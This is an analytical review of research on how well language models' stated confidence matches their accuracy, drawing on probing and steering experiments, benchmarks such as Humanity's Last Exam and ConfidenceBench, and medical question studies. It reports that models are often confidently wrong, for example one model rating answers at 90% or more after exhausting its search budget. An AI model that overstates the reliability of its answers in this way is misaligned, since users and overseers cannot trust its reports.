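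For phrases, the part of self-reports that token probability could not predict still predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. In the reverse test, the part of token probability that self-reports could not predict had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision. Kumaran concluded that self-reports reflect a separate readiness to commit.

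The test doesn't fully exclude the threshold account. If the model applies its cutoff to the noisy estimate, noise that pushes the estimate below the cutoff will also make the model abstain. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. The results do count against a version in which noise enters only when the model writes its confidence. In several combinations, the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Random noise would not explain that difference, but its direction varied.

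The design may also favor a link between the self-report and the decision, because both come from calls in which the model rereads its previous answer, while token probability comes from the original answer. P(True) would be a useful comparison because it also has the model reread the answer. Whichever account is right, a user who sees the self-reported number learns more about whether the model would stand by its answer than about whether the answer is true.

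### Where the number comes from inside the model

Researchers can look at an open model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used them in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for confidence.

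They found that the model had already assessed the answer by the line break that followed it, before reaching the request for its confidence. When they copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. In a shorter prompt, preventing the last token before the confidence number from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. Cutting that token's link to the line break changed the number about 21% of the time, roughly twice as often as the control. The model seems to retrieve an assessment it made as soon as the answer was complete.

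This assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This is consistent with the disagreement between stated confidence and token probabilities in other studies.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how the confidence a model states relates to its internal information about its accuracy. They trained probes, which are simple formulas applied to the activations, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, both probes predicted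 fairly well, but their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Right angles between the probes' directions don't prove this on their own, because the probes can still give related readings if the activations they use tend to vary together. The prompt also told the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem, so the result applies to confidence stated before answering.

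When they asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, directions based on average activations became opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But their printed prompt puts the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the number. The finding is therefore not evidence against putting the confidence rating after the reasoning.

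They then corrected the stated number by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. The accuracy probe, trained on graded answers, supplied the estimate, and steering made the model write it. On competition math, this lowered ECE from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B. A developer with access to the activations could use the probe's estimate directly.

### The steering test in Gemma 4

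Kumaran probed the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. One probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, and another had an AUROC of 0.66 for predicting whether its answer was correct. The two probes' directions were again almost at right angles. At the end of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appeared once the model had an answer.

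To test for cause and effect, Kumaran took the average activations for answers with high stated confidence and subtracted those for answers with low stated confidence to get a direction. Kumaran did the same for token probability and removed the part the two directions had in common. In a test on 200 questions, adding the remaining direction during the second stage changed the model's decisions. Pushing toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with.

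The direction specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so both kinds of signal can affect the decision to abstain. The test supports the claim that something associated with high or low self-reports, and separate from token probability, can influence what the model does later, but it doesn't show that the written number itself causes the decision.

An earlier test by Kumaran and colleagues, in the same study as the threshold experiments with GPT-4o, produced a larger effect. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence lowered abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. However, they had built the steering direction partly from the model's probability of abstaining, so some effect on abstention was to be expected. Without steering or a stated threshold, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain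 at a corrected token probability of about 77%, as if it had its own cutoff. In all four models they analyzed, self-reports helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probability.

### From open models to closed ones

A probe shows that researchers can extract information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read correctness from several positions in the prompt where steering had no effect on the stated confidence. Steering and copying activations provide stronger evidence because they change the model's behavior, but the effects of these changes may differ from what normally happens.

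Researchers outside the companies can't run either kind of test on GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude because they can't see the activations. The behavioral part of Kumaran's finding extends to closed models, since GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash were among those tested. The internal part may not, because closed models can be much larger and their developers disclose little about the post-training that shapes how they report confidence.

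Even closely related open models differ in how much their internal directions for self-reports and token probability overlap. In Gemma 3, the similarity was about 0.80, so high that Kumaran did not attempt the separated steering test. In Gemma 4, it was between 0.35 and 0.48. Tran trained a probe to recognize correct first answers in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probe's reading rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. On questions left out of the probe's training, the result held for that model and Llama 3 8B, but not for four others.

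## Benchmarks that put one confidence prompt to many models

Outside researchers can't look inside closed models, but they can send all of them the same questions with the same request for confidence. A benchmark of this kind scores each model's confidence numbers by the same rule, so only the model changes.

Such a score shows only that one model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than another's with this prompt and these questions. It doesn't show whether the better model knows more about its own limits or the wording simply suits it. Yang and colleagues found that the best confidence prompt for small models was not the best one for large models, so a benchmark built on either prompt would have favored one group. Separating the two explanations takes at least two prompts, and each benchmark described here used only one.

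### The prompt and the judge in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge, written by nearly 1,000 experts. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports.

The system message tells the model to reply with an explanation, then an answer, then "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". The prompt requests a confidence score instead of a probability and doesn't define the ends of the scale, so the right number for a blind guess is unclear. The setup dates from 2024, when the SimpleQA paper asked models for a confidence along with each answer. Kalai and colleagues later used SimpleQA's short factual questions for their threshold test.

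The tested model doesn't have to write JSON, because a second model, o3-mini, reads the reply, compares the answer with the official one and fills in a structured form with its reasoning, its verdict and the stated confidence. If the reply contains no confidence, o3-mini enters 100. A model that omits its confidence on a question it gets wrong therefore receives the largest possible penalty, and readers can't tell from the score whether it was overconfident or left out the number.

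### Root-mean-square calibration error

The benchmark's measure of calibration is a relative of ECE. It uses the same gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, but squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If half of a model's answers have a gap of 0 and the other half have a gap of 60 points, ECE is 30 points and the root-mean-square error is about 42. With the same bins, the root-mean-square error is never smaller than ECE, so a figure from this benchmark will tend to look worse than an ECE from another paper.

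Accuracy strongly affects calibration error. If a model writes 95% after every answer, its error is 95 minus its accuracy, so the error is 90 points at 5% accuracy and 49 points at 46%. The error falls because more answers are correct, even though the model's stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The published figures also limit how high a model's average confidence can have been. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy is a weighted average of the gaps in the bins, so

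$$\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; \text{RMS}.$$

Mean confidence therefore can't exceed accuracy plus the error. It reaches this limit only if the model is overconfident by the same amount in every bin.

### Two years of leaderboard figures

The table applies both calculations to the launch results and to figures from 2026. The older rows come from Phan and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the text-only questions. The newer rows are Scale AI's figures as reprinted in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro come from a February version of the article, and the rest from a May 2026 version. Scale AI created the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety.

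| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always wrote 95% | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 91 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 90 | 93% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 87 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73 | 87 | 82% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 80 | 82 | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 71 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 63 | 81% |
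| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 61 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 59 | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 54 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 51 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 49 | 97% |

Calibration error fell by 37 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but accuracy rose by 42 points, so better answers could account for the whole improvement. A model with the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro that always reported 95% confidence would have a slightly smaller error.

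Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro did better. Their errors are 15 and 13 points lower than if they had always written 95%, and their mean confidence can't have been above about 80% and 82%, so they must have written numbers below 95% at least some of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether they were less confident on the questions they got wrong, because a model that wrote 80% after every answer would have a similar score.

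The error is most informative for models with nearly the same accuracy. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* listed one model with an accuracy of 21.6% and an error of 72, and another with 20.3% and 34. Since their accuracy was similar, the 38-point difference in error must come from the confidence numbers. In late November 2026, the second-place model on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, in third place, had 46.4% and 51. The leader had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. If accuracy keeps rising, even a model that always writes 95% will soon have a fairly low error.

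Scale Labs ranks the models by accuracy, although it calls calibration error an important metric. Among newer results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an accuracy of 46.1% but no published calibration error, and Scale Labs lists only accuracies in its overview of a newer subset called Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond). As Kalai and colleagues argued about benchmarks generally, ranking models by accuracy gives developers no reason to train them to admit doubt.

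### Questions selected for failure

Phan and colleagues interpret the launch results as a sign of hallucination, since the models gave wrong answers with high confidence. The way they chose the questions weakens this interpretation. A question reached a human reviewer only if several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, failed to answer it correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed.

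Keeping only the questions a model fails can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 submitted questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 80 right. The filter removes those 80 and keeps the 20 it got wrong. On the finished benchmark, the model's accuracy at 80% confidence is zero, so its calibration error is 80 points.

The test was made of questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had answered wrongly, so their calibration errors at launch are weak evidence of their calibration on ordinary questions. This is less of a problem for Grok 2, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which weren't used to filter the questions but still had errors of 87, 73 and 80. Models tend to share mistakes, though, so the filter must have made the test harder for these three too.

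An expert with a very hard problem is likely to notice that it is hard and distrust a quick answer. The errors suggest that the models did not, at least with this prompt. That matters to anyone who plans to use a model on research-level questions, whatever the model's calibration elsewhere.

### Wrong keys look like overconfidence

Experts dispute a substantial share of the official answers. Phan and colleagues had specialists audit a sample of 200 questions, let the question writers respond, and estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. On a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers in text-only chemistry and biology could be wrong, according to the February version of the Wikipedia article.

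A wrong answer key makes a correct answer count as an error but doesn't change the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 90%, and 90 of them are correct. If 15 of the keys are wrong, spread evenly, the judge marks 13 or 14 of the correct answers as errors. The measured accuracy is then about 76%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 14 points. Wrong keys rarely cause wrong answers to be marked correct, because the answer and the key would have to contain the same mistake.

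The difficulty filter made this worse. A question with a wrong key passes the filter when every model answers it correctly, since none of the answers match the key. Human reviewers missed some of these questions, partly because they didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

Wrong answer keys can't explain the launch results, where calibration errors were above 80. They lower measured accuracy by at most the share of questions that have them, so even if every disputed key was wrong, they added no more than 15 points to the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. But 15 points is a large part of the error for the six most accurate models in the table, which have errors of 38 to 51. Wrong keys also lower the measured accuracy of better models more, because more of their correct answers are marked wrong.

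The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have corrected the questions several times. They removed errors reported by the public in early 2025 before settling on the 2,500 questions. The peer-reviewed paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. HLE-Rolling, a separate set that is continually revised, had its latest release in September 2026. That release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a model's error could change between versions because of the corrections or the harder questions.

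### ConfidenceBench and its human tester

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, avoided some of these problems with a small private test made to measure confidence. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in four equal groups. Spatial questions require the model to imagine objects moving, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Mathematical questions involve calculations in which one slip produces a plausible wrong option. Word lookup questions ask for a specific word from a well-known book. The "unknowable" questions concern facts that only someone on the spot could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

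The prompt specifies a JSON object with the answer, then the probability that it is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the options. It is clearer than the prompt in Humanity's Last Exam, but has no field for reasoning. Fifteen models answered every question three times. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

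The main measure is the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as stated confidence. The table therefore also shows the score each participant would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with a constant number | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
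| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct answers, but Claude's confidence numbers raised its score about twice as much as Gemini's did, compared with stating the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than it would have by writing 69% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a constant number.

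The human tester scored practically the same as the two best models, since scores varied by about 0.01 from run to run. But the tester had the lowest accuracy of the three, and their confidence numbers improved their score more than any model's did in the table. A single volunteer with a one-minute limit can't represent people in general, but the result does show that someone who got 30% of these questions wrong could still be well calibrated on them.

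ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that more reasoning and larger models both improve calibration. The evidence for reasoning is thin. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard and 0.121 with high, and the variation between runs was up to 0.016. The evidence for size is better, since each Claude Opus model beat the Sonnet model of its generation and the larger Gemini models beat the smaller ones. But GPT-5 Mini and Nano, with scores of 0.131 and 0.133, did better than full GPT-5 with low reasoning effort.

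The scoring rule for refusals may have helped the small GPT-5 models. Some models declined to reproduce text from books for copyright reasons, and the rule treats a refusal as a random choice with 25% confidence, which is a perfectly calibrated guess. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in almost 19% of its replies, mostly on word lookup, while the Claude models almost always answered and so risked being confidently wrong.

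### Unknowable questions and the number 25

On the unknowable questions, the human tester was right 28% of the time, about what guessing would give. The better models mostly gave 25% as their confidence, which seems ideal for such questions, but they were right far more often than that, so they were underconfident. The questions can't have been entirely unknowable. Some kiosk colors are more common than others, and a model trained on a lot of text about cities can make an educated guess.

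ffrench-Constant and colleagues see this as a mild fault, since underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. It also illustrates the limits of a single prompt. The models may have recognized that they couldn't know the answer, or they may have sorted the question into the category of guesses and copied the number that the prompt assigns to guesses. A model that had really estimated its chances would have written something higher than 25%. A version of the prompt without that number would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

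The results also differ sharply from those of Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a calibration error of 0.086 on this benchmark and 51 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and Claude Opus 4.6 has 0.069 and 46 points. Only one of the two measures squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but that can't account for a difference this large. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are much harder, many have disputed answer keys, and its prompt gives less guidance about the confidence scale. Neither figure describes a model's calibration in general.

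### Six models in a room full of documents

A more recent test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), covers models released in 2026. It gave six leading models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions, such as whether a fund's rules allowed it to buy more of a certain bond. The models searched the folder with software tools and returned a JSON object with an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they relied on. The folder held only the relevant documents in the clean condition and all the documents in the buried condition. Each model answered each question three times per condition.

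Sánchez also gave five of the six models a short quiz about reading charts, and most of them scored above 95%. Together the tests show how confident two models were as the questions became harder. Some of the means below combine figures that Sánchez reports for separate confidence bands. Claude's mean for the buried documents leaves out four wrong answers given without a confidence number. Claude got 81% of the other answers right.

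| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy | GPT-5.6 Sol, mean confidence | Claude Fable 5, accuracy | Claude Fable 5, mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 97% | 98 | 97% | 89 |
| Clean documents | 83% | 99 | 89% | 92 |
| Buried documents | 79% | 98 | 78% | 88 |

On the chart quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by eight points. On the documents, Claude was close to calibrated or mildly overconfident, and GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 16 to 19 points. Each model's average confidence hardly changed between the two. Much of Claude's better calibration on the documents therefore comes from its tendency to report confidence near 90, which happened to suit questions of that difficulty.

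Claude's confidence ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the buried condition, Claude was right on 72 of the 81 answers it rated at 90 or more, 17 of the 26 it rated in the 80s, and one of the six it rated below 60. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or more. Treating answers within a band as tied gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for Claude and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol put every answer in the top band, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

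GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence seems not to have accounted for even obvious warning signs. In the buried condition, it ran out of its search budget 25 times and had to answer with what it had found. Only 11 of those answers were correct. It rated just five answers in the whole condition below 90, so at least 20 of these 25 must have had a confidence of 90 or more.

Grading errors inflate these gaps somewhat. The grading program rejected correct answers written in an unlisted form, such as "$8.4M" when the key was "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed for such variants, 46 answers changed from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. Two questions were also defective. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the buried condition had a confidence of at least 80, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. Inflating the error rate by about 3 percentage points explains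 only a small part of a 16-point gap, unless the grading mistakes were concentrated in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

### Differences that recur across prompts

The benchmarks use different prompts and questions, so a trait that appears in several of them is more likely to belong to the model. The best example is Gemini 3.1 Pro's high confidence. Dai and Wang found that it rated about two-thirds of its answers at 100. In the chart quiz, its mean confidence was 98 and its accuracy was 84%. Its error in Humanity's Last Exam was as large as one would expect from a model that nearly always writes a number in the high 90s. The exception is ConfidenceBench, whose prompt was the only one of the four that told the model which number to write for a blind guess.

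Anthropic's models seem to state somewhat lower confidence. Claude Opus 4.6's average stated confidence was at most about 80% on Humanity's Last Exam, and it was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 90 in Sánchez's tests. The evidence doesn't support a similar generalization about OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 98 almost regardless of the task, while GPT-5.4 Pro averaged at most 82% on Humanity's Last Exam. Either the exam's much harder questions or differences between the two models could explain that gap.

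### Forecasts for open conjectures

GPT-5.6 Sol can report lower confidence on a different kind of task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each a probability of success, then spent up to three weeks on them, using web search, computation and several copies working in parallel. These probabilities were forecasts made before the attempt, unlike most of the confidence numbers above.

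Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 entries. Eight were already solved when the model made its forecasts, and five had no clear or faithful statement to prove or disprove. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs checked in the programming language Lean, but its forecasts implied that it would settle about 54.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
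| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The mean stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103, which gives an ECE of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% for every problem or the roughly 0.09 from stating 10%. The model often stated a high probability when it had only a plausible first step of a proof. For example, it stated 90% for a problem on minimal surfaces but could only reduce the problem to inequalities that it failed to prove.

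The model chose the problems itself, using its own forecasts, which is a fairer form of selection than the filter in Humanity's Last Exam. That filter selects by outcome, which can make good calibration look bad. Selecting by forecast avoids this, because a calibrated forecaster who kept only problems rated at 50% or more would still solve 60% of those rated at 60%. It still leaves open whether the model's low forecasts are any better than its high ones.

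The forecasts were more useful for ranking problems than as probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. A mathematician with a limited computing budget would have done well to try the highest-rated problems first.

With only nine successes, even the ranking is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for AUROC runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. If the forecasts had been unrelated to success, at least four of the nine solved problems would still have ranked in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The model also used the same argument for some of the nine, including three linked problems that it settled together, so there were fewer than nine independent successes.

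## Medical question studies and experiments with human readers

Much of the applied research on self-reported confidence comes from medicine, partly because a confident wrong answer can harm a patient. Medicine is also convenient to study because medical schools and licensing boards have written huge numbers of multiple-choice questions with official answers, so a program can grade the replies. Of 519 evaluations of language models in health care published between January 2022 and February 2024, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exams. Only 5% used real patient data, and 1.2% measured calibration or uncertainty.

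### Exam questions and patients' questions

A medical exam question supplies the facts that matter and offers four or five options, one of them right. The options can also help a model notice that its first answer is wrong, because that answer may not be listed. But a patient may leave out the decisive fact, and the patient's question may have several acceptable answers.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, sorted the questions in 200 Reddit posts about radiology reports into ten types. Four types made up 76% of the questions: what a finding means for the patient's health, what to do next, what the report says overall, and what a term means. Most such questions have no answer key, so someone has to judge each reply, and the judge's mistakes affect the calibration figures. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic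 Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the reliance on multiple-choice questions a critical limitation of existing research.

### Six models at the Charité

The broadest recent exam study is *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), from the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. Six models each answered the same 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large set of medical school questions.

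The first prompt told the model that it was an experienced physician and asked for an explanation and the letter of the correct option. The second repeated the question with the answer and asked the model to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0 to 100, where 100 meant "definitely certain". This wording is awkward because a model that took "uncertainty" literally would reverse the scale. The results suggest that the models mostly followed the labels at the ends of the scale.

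The table shows averages over the specialties. The last column is the ECE each model would have had if it had reported a confidence of 100 for every answer, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always wrote 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
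| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, but its confidence numbers were hardly better calibrated than a constant 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were clearly better calibrated than a constant 100. But each model's accuracy varied so little between specialties that all six would have had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) if they had given their own overall accuracy as their confidence every time.

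Some of the measured calibration error is also sampling noise. A model that always gave 90% as its confidence and had exactly a 90% chance of being right on each question would still have an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.024 in samples of 100 questions.

Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Average ECE was 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. These specialties also had the highest and lowest accuracy, respectively, so the models may have reported similar confidence in both but made more mistakes in social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that some specialties have more ambiguous official answers, but they did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions.

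Their main advice, to report calibration separately for each specialty, is sensible because a single average can hide a field in which the model is often confidently wrong. They also write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, but this doesn't follow, since a model that is always right and always states 90% confidence also has an ECE of 0.10.

### Twelve models and one correlation

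Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, used 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. GPT-4 rephrased each one twice, which brought the total to 1,965, but the rephrased questions test the same knowledge as the originals. Twelve models returned a JSON object with their answer and a confidence for each of the four options, adding up to 100%. The table shows seven of the models.

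| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 59.0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 53.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.4% |

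Omar and colleagues' main result is a correlation of −0.40 between the models' accuracy and their mean confidence in correct answers, so the weaker models tended to be more confident. They calculated it across models and specialties, so each model is counted several times. Using one pair of averages per model gives a correlation of −0.43, but with only 12 models, a value that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

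Even a strong correlation across models can't show that any one model is calibrated. Suppose three models are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and always state confidence of 80%, 85% and 90% respectively. The correlation between accuracy and confidence is 1, but the first model is overconfident by 30 points, and because each model's confidence never changes, it gives no sign of which answers are wrong. The negative correlation does show that at least some of the models are badly calibrated, because if all of them were well calibrated, each one's average confidence would match its accuracy and the correlation would be close to 1.

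The last two columns of the table are more useful, because they compare each model with itself. Qwen2 72B's mean confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but it was only two points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Llama 3 70B had the largest difference, at 5.9 points, followed by GPT-4o at 5.4 (the abstract wrongly puts GPT-4o first). Given how widely GPT-4o's confidence scores varied, its 5.4-point difference corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6. Four of the 12 models were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

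GPT-4o was underconfident here by 11 points, which is unusual. Having to divide 100% among four options may have lowered its stated confidence. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o is the only one that also appears in the Charité study.

### Before the answer and with it

Two other medical studies asked for confidence in very different ways, and both found almost no relationship between confidence and accuracy. In the first, *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 150 questions from a review book for psychiatrists. Before answering, each model rated from 1 to 100 how likely it was to produce an accurate and relevant answer, so the rating could reflect only the question, not a particular answer.

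GPT-4o rated its confidence above 70 on every question. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly but rated its confidence below 20 on most of them, including 65% of those it got right and 63% of those it got wrong. For both models, the correlation between confidence and correctness was close to zero. For GPT-3.5, the correlation is weakly negative in the abstract but weakly positive (0.21) in the results table. The table is probably right, since GPT-3.5's average confidence was slightly higher for its correct answers.

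The position of the number can't be the whole explanation. Each model also answered every question ten times, and the consistency of those answers correlated with correctness at 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. Consistency is also a property of the question, not of one answer. The models' behavior therefore contained information about which questions they would get wrong, but the numbers they wrote did not reflect it. Each repeat prompt listed the model's previous answers, which may have made the answers more or less consistent than they would be in separate chats.

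Shin and colleagues asked chat models for a rating from 1 to 10 with each answer. They took 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital and had GPT-4o write ten questions about each in the voice of a patient, such as "Can you summarize the overall findings in simple words?" GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 answered each question with and without details such as the patient's age and insurance, producing 12,000 answers. The prompt required a JSON object with a rationale before the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each answer as accurate, incomplete or seriously wrong.

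The models used only a small part of the scale. Grok rated 69% of its answers 10, GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers 9, and Claude rated 71% of its answers 9. Among GPT-4o mini's answers rated 8 or higher, 16.1% were inadequate, the same as its overall rate. The correlation between rating and quality was at most 0.124 for any model. About nine in ten of the most serious errors were in answers rated 8 or higher, though the paper's counts of these errors range from 131 to 146.

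Those figures depend on Gemini's marks, which seem to have been much too strict. Radiologists reviewed a sample of 1,200 answers, and their final verdict was that 99 of the 121 Gemini had marked as inadequate were accurate. They found 34 inadequate answers in total, 12 of which Gemini had missed. If the other 10,800 answers are similar, most of the "errors" in the analysis were acceptable answers. Mistakes in marking usually weaken a correlation, so the true relationship between confidence and quality may be stronger than 0.124. However, the clustering of confidence ratings at 9 and 10 doesn't depend on the marks, and it limits how well the ratings could separate good answers from bad ones.

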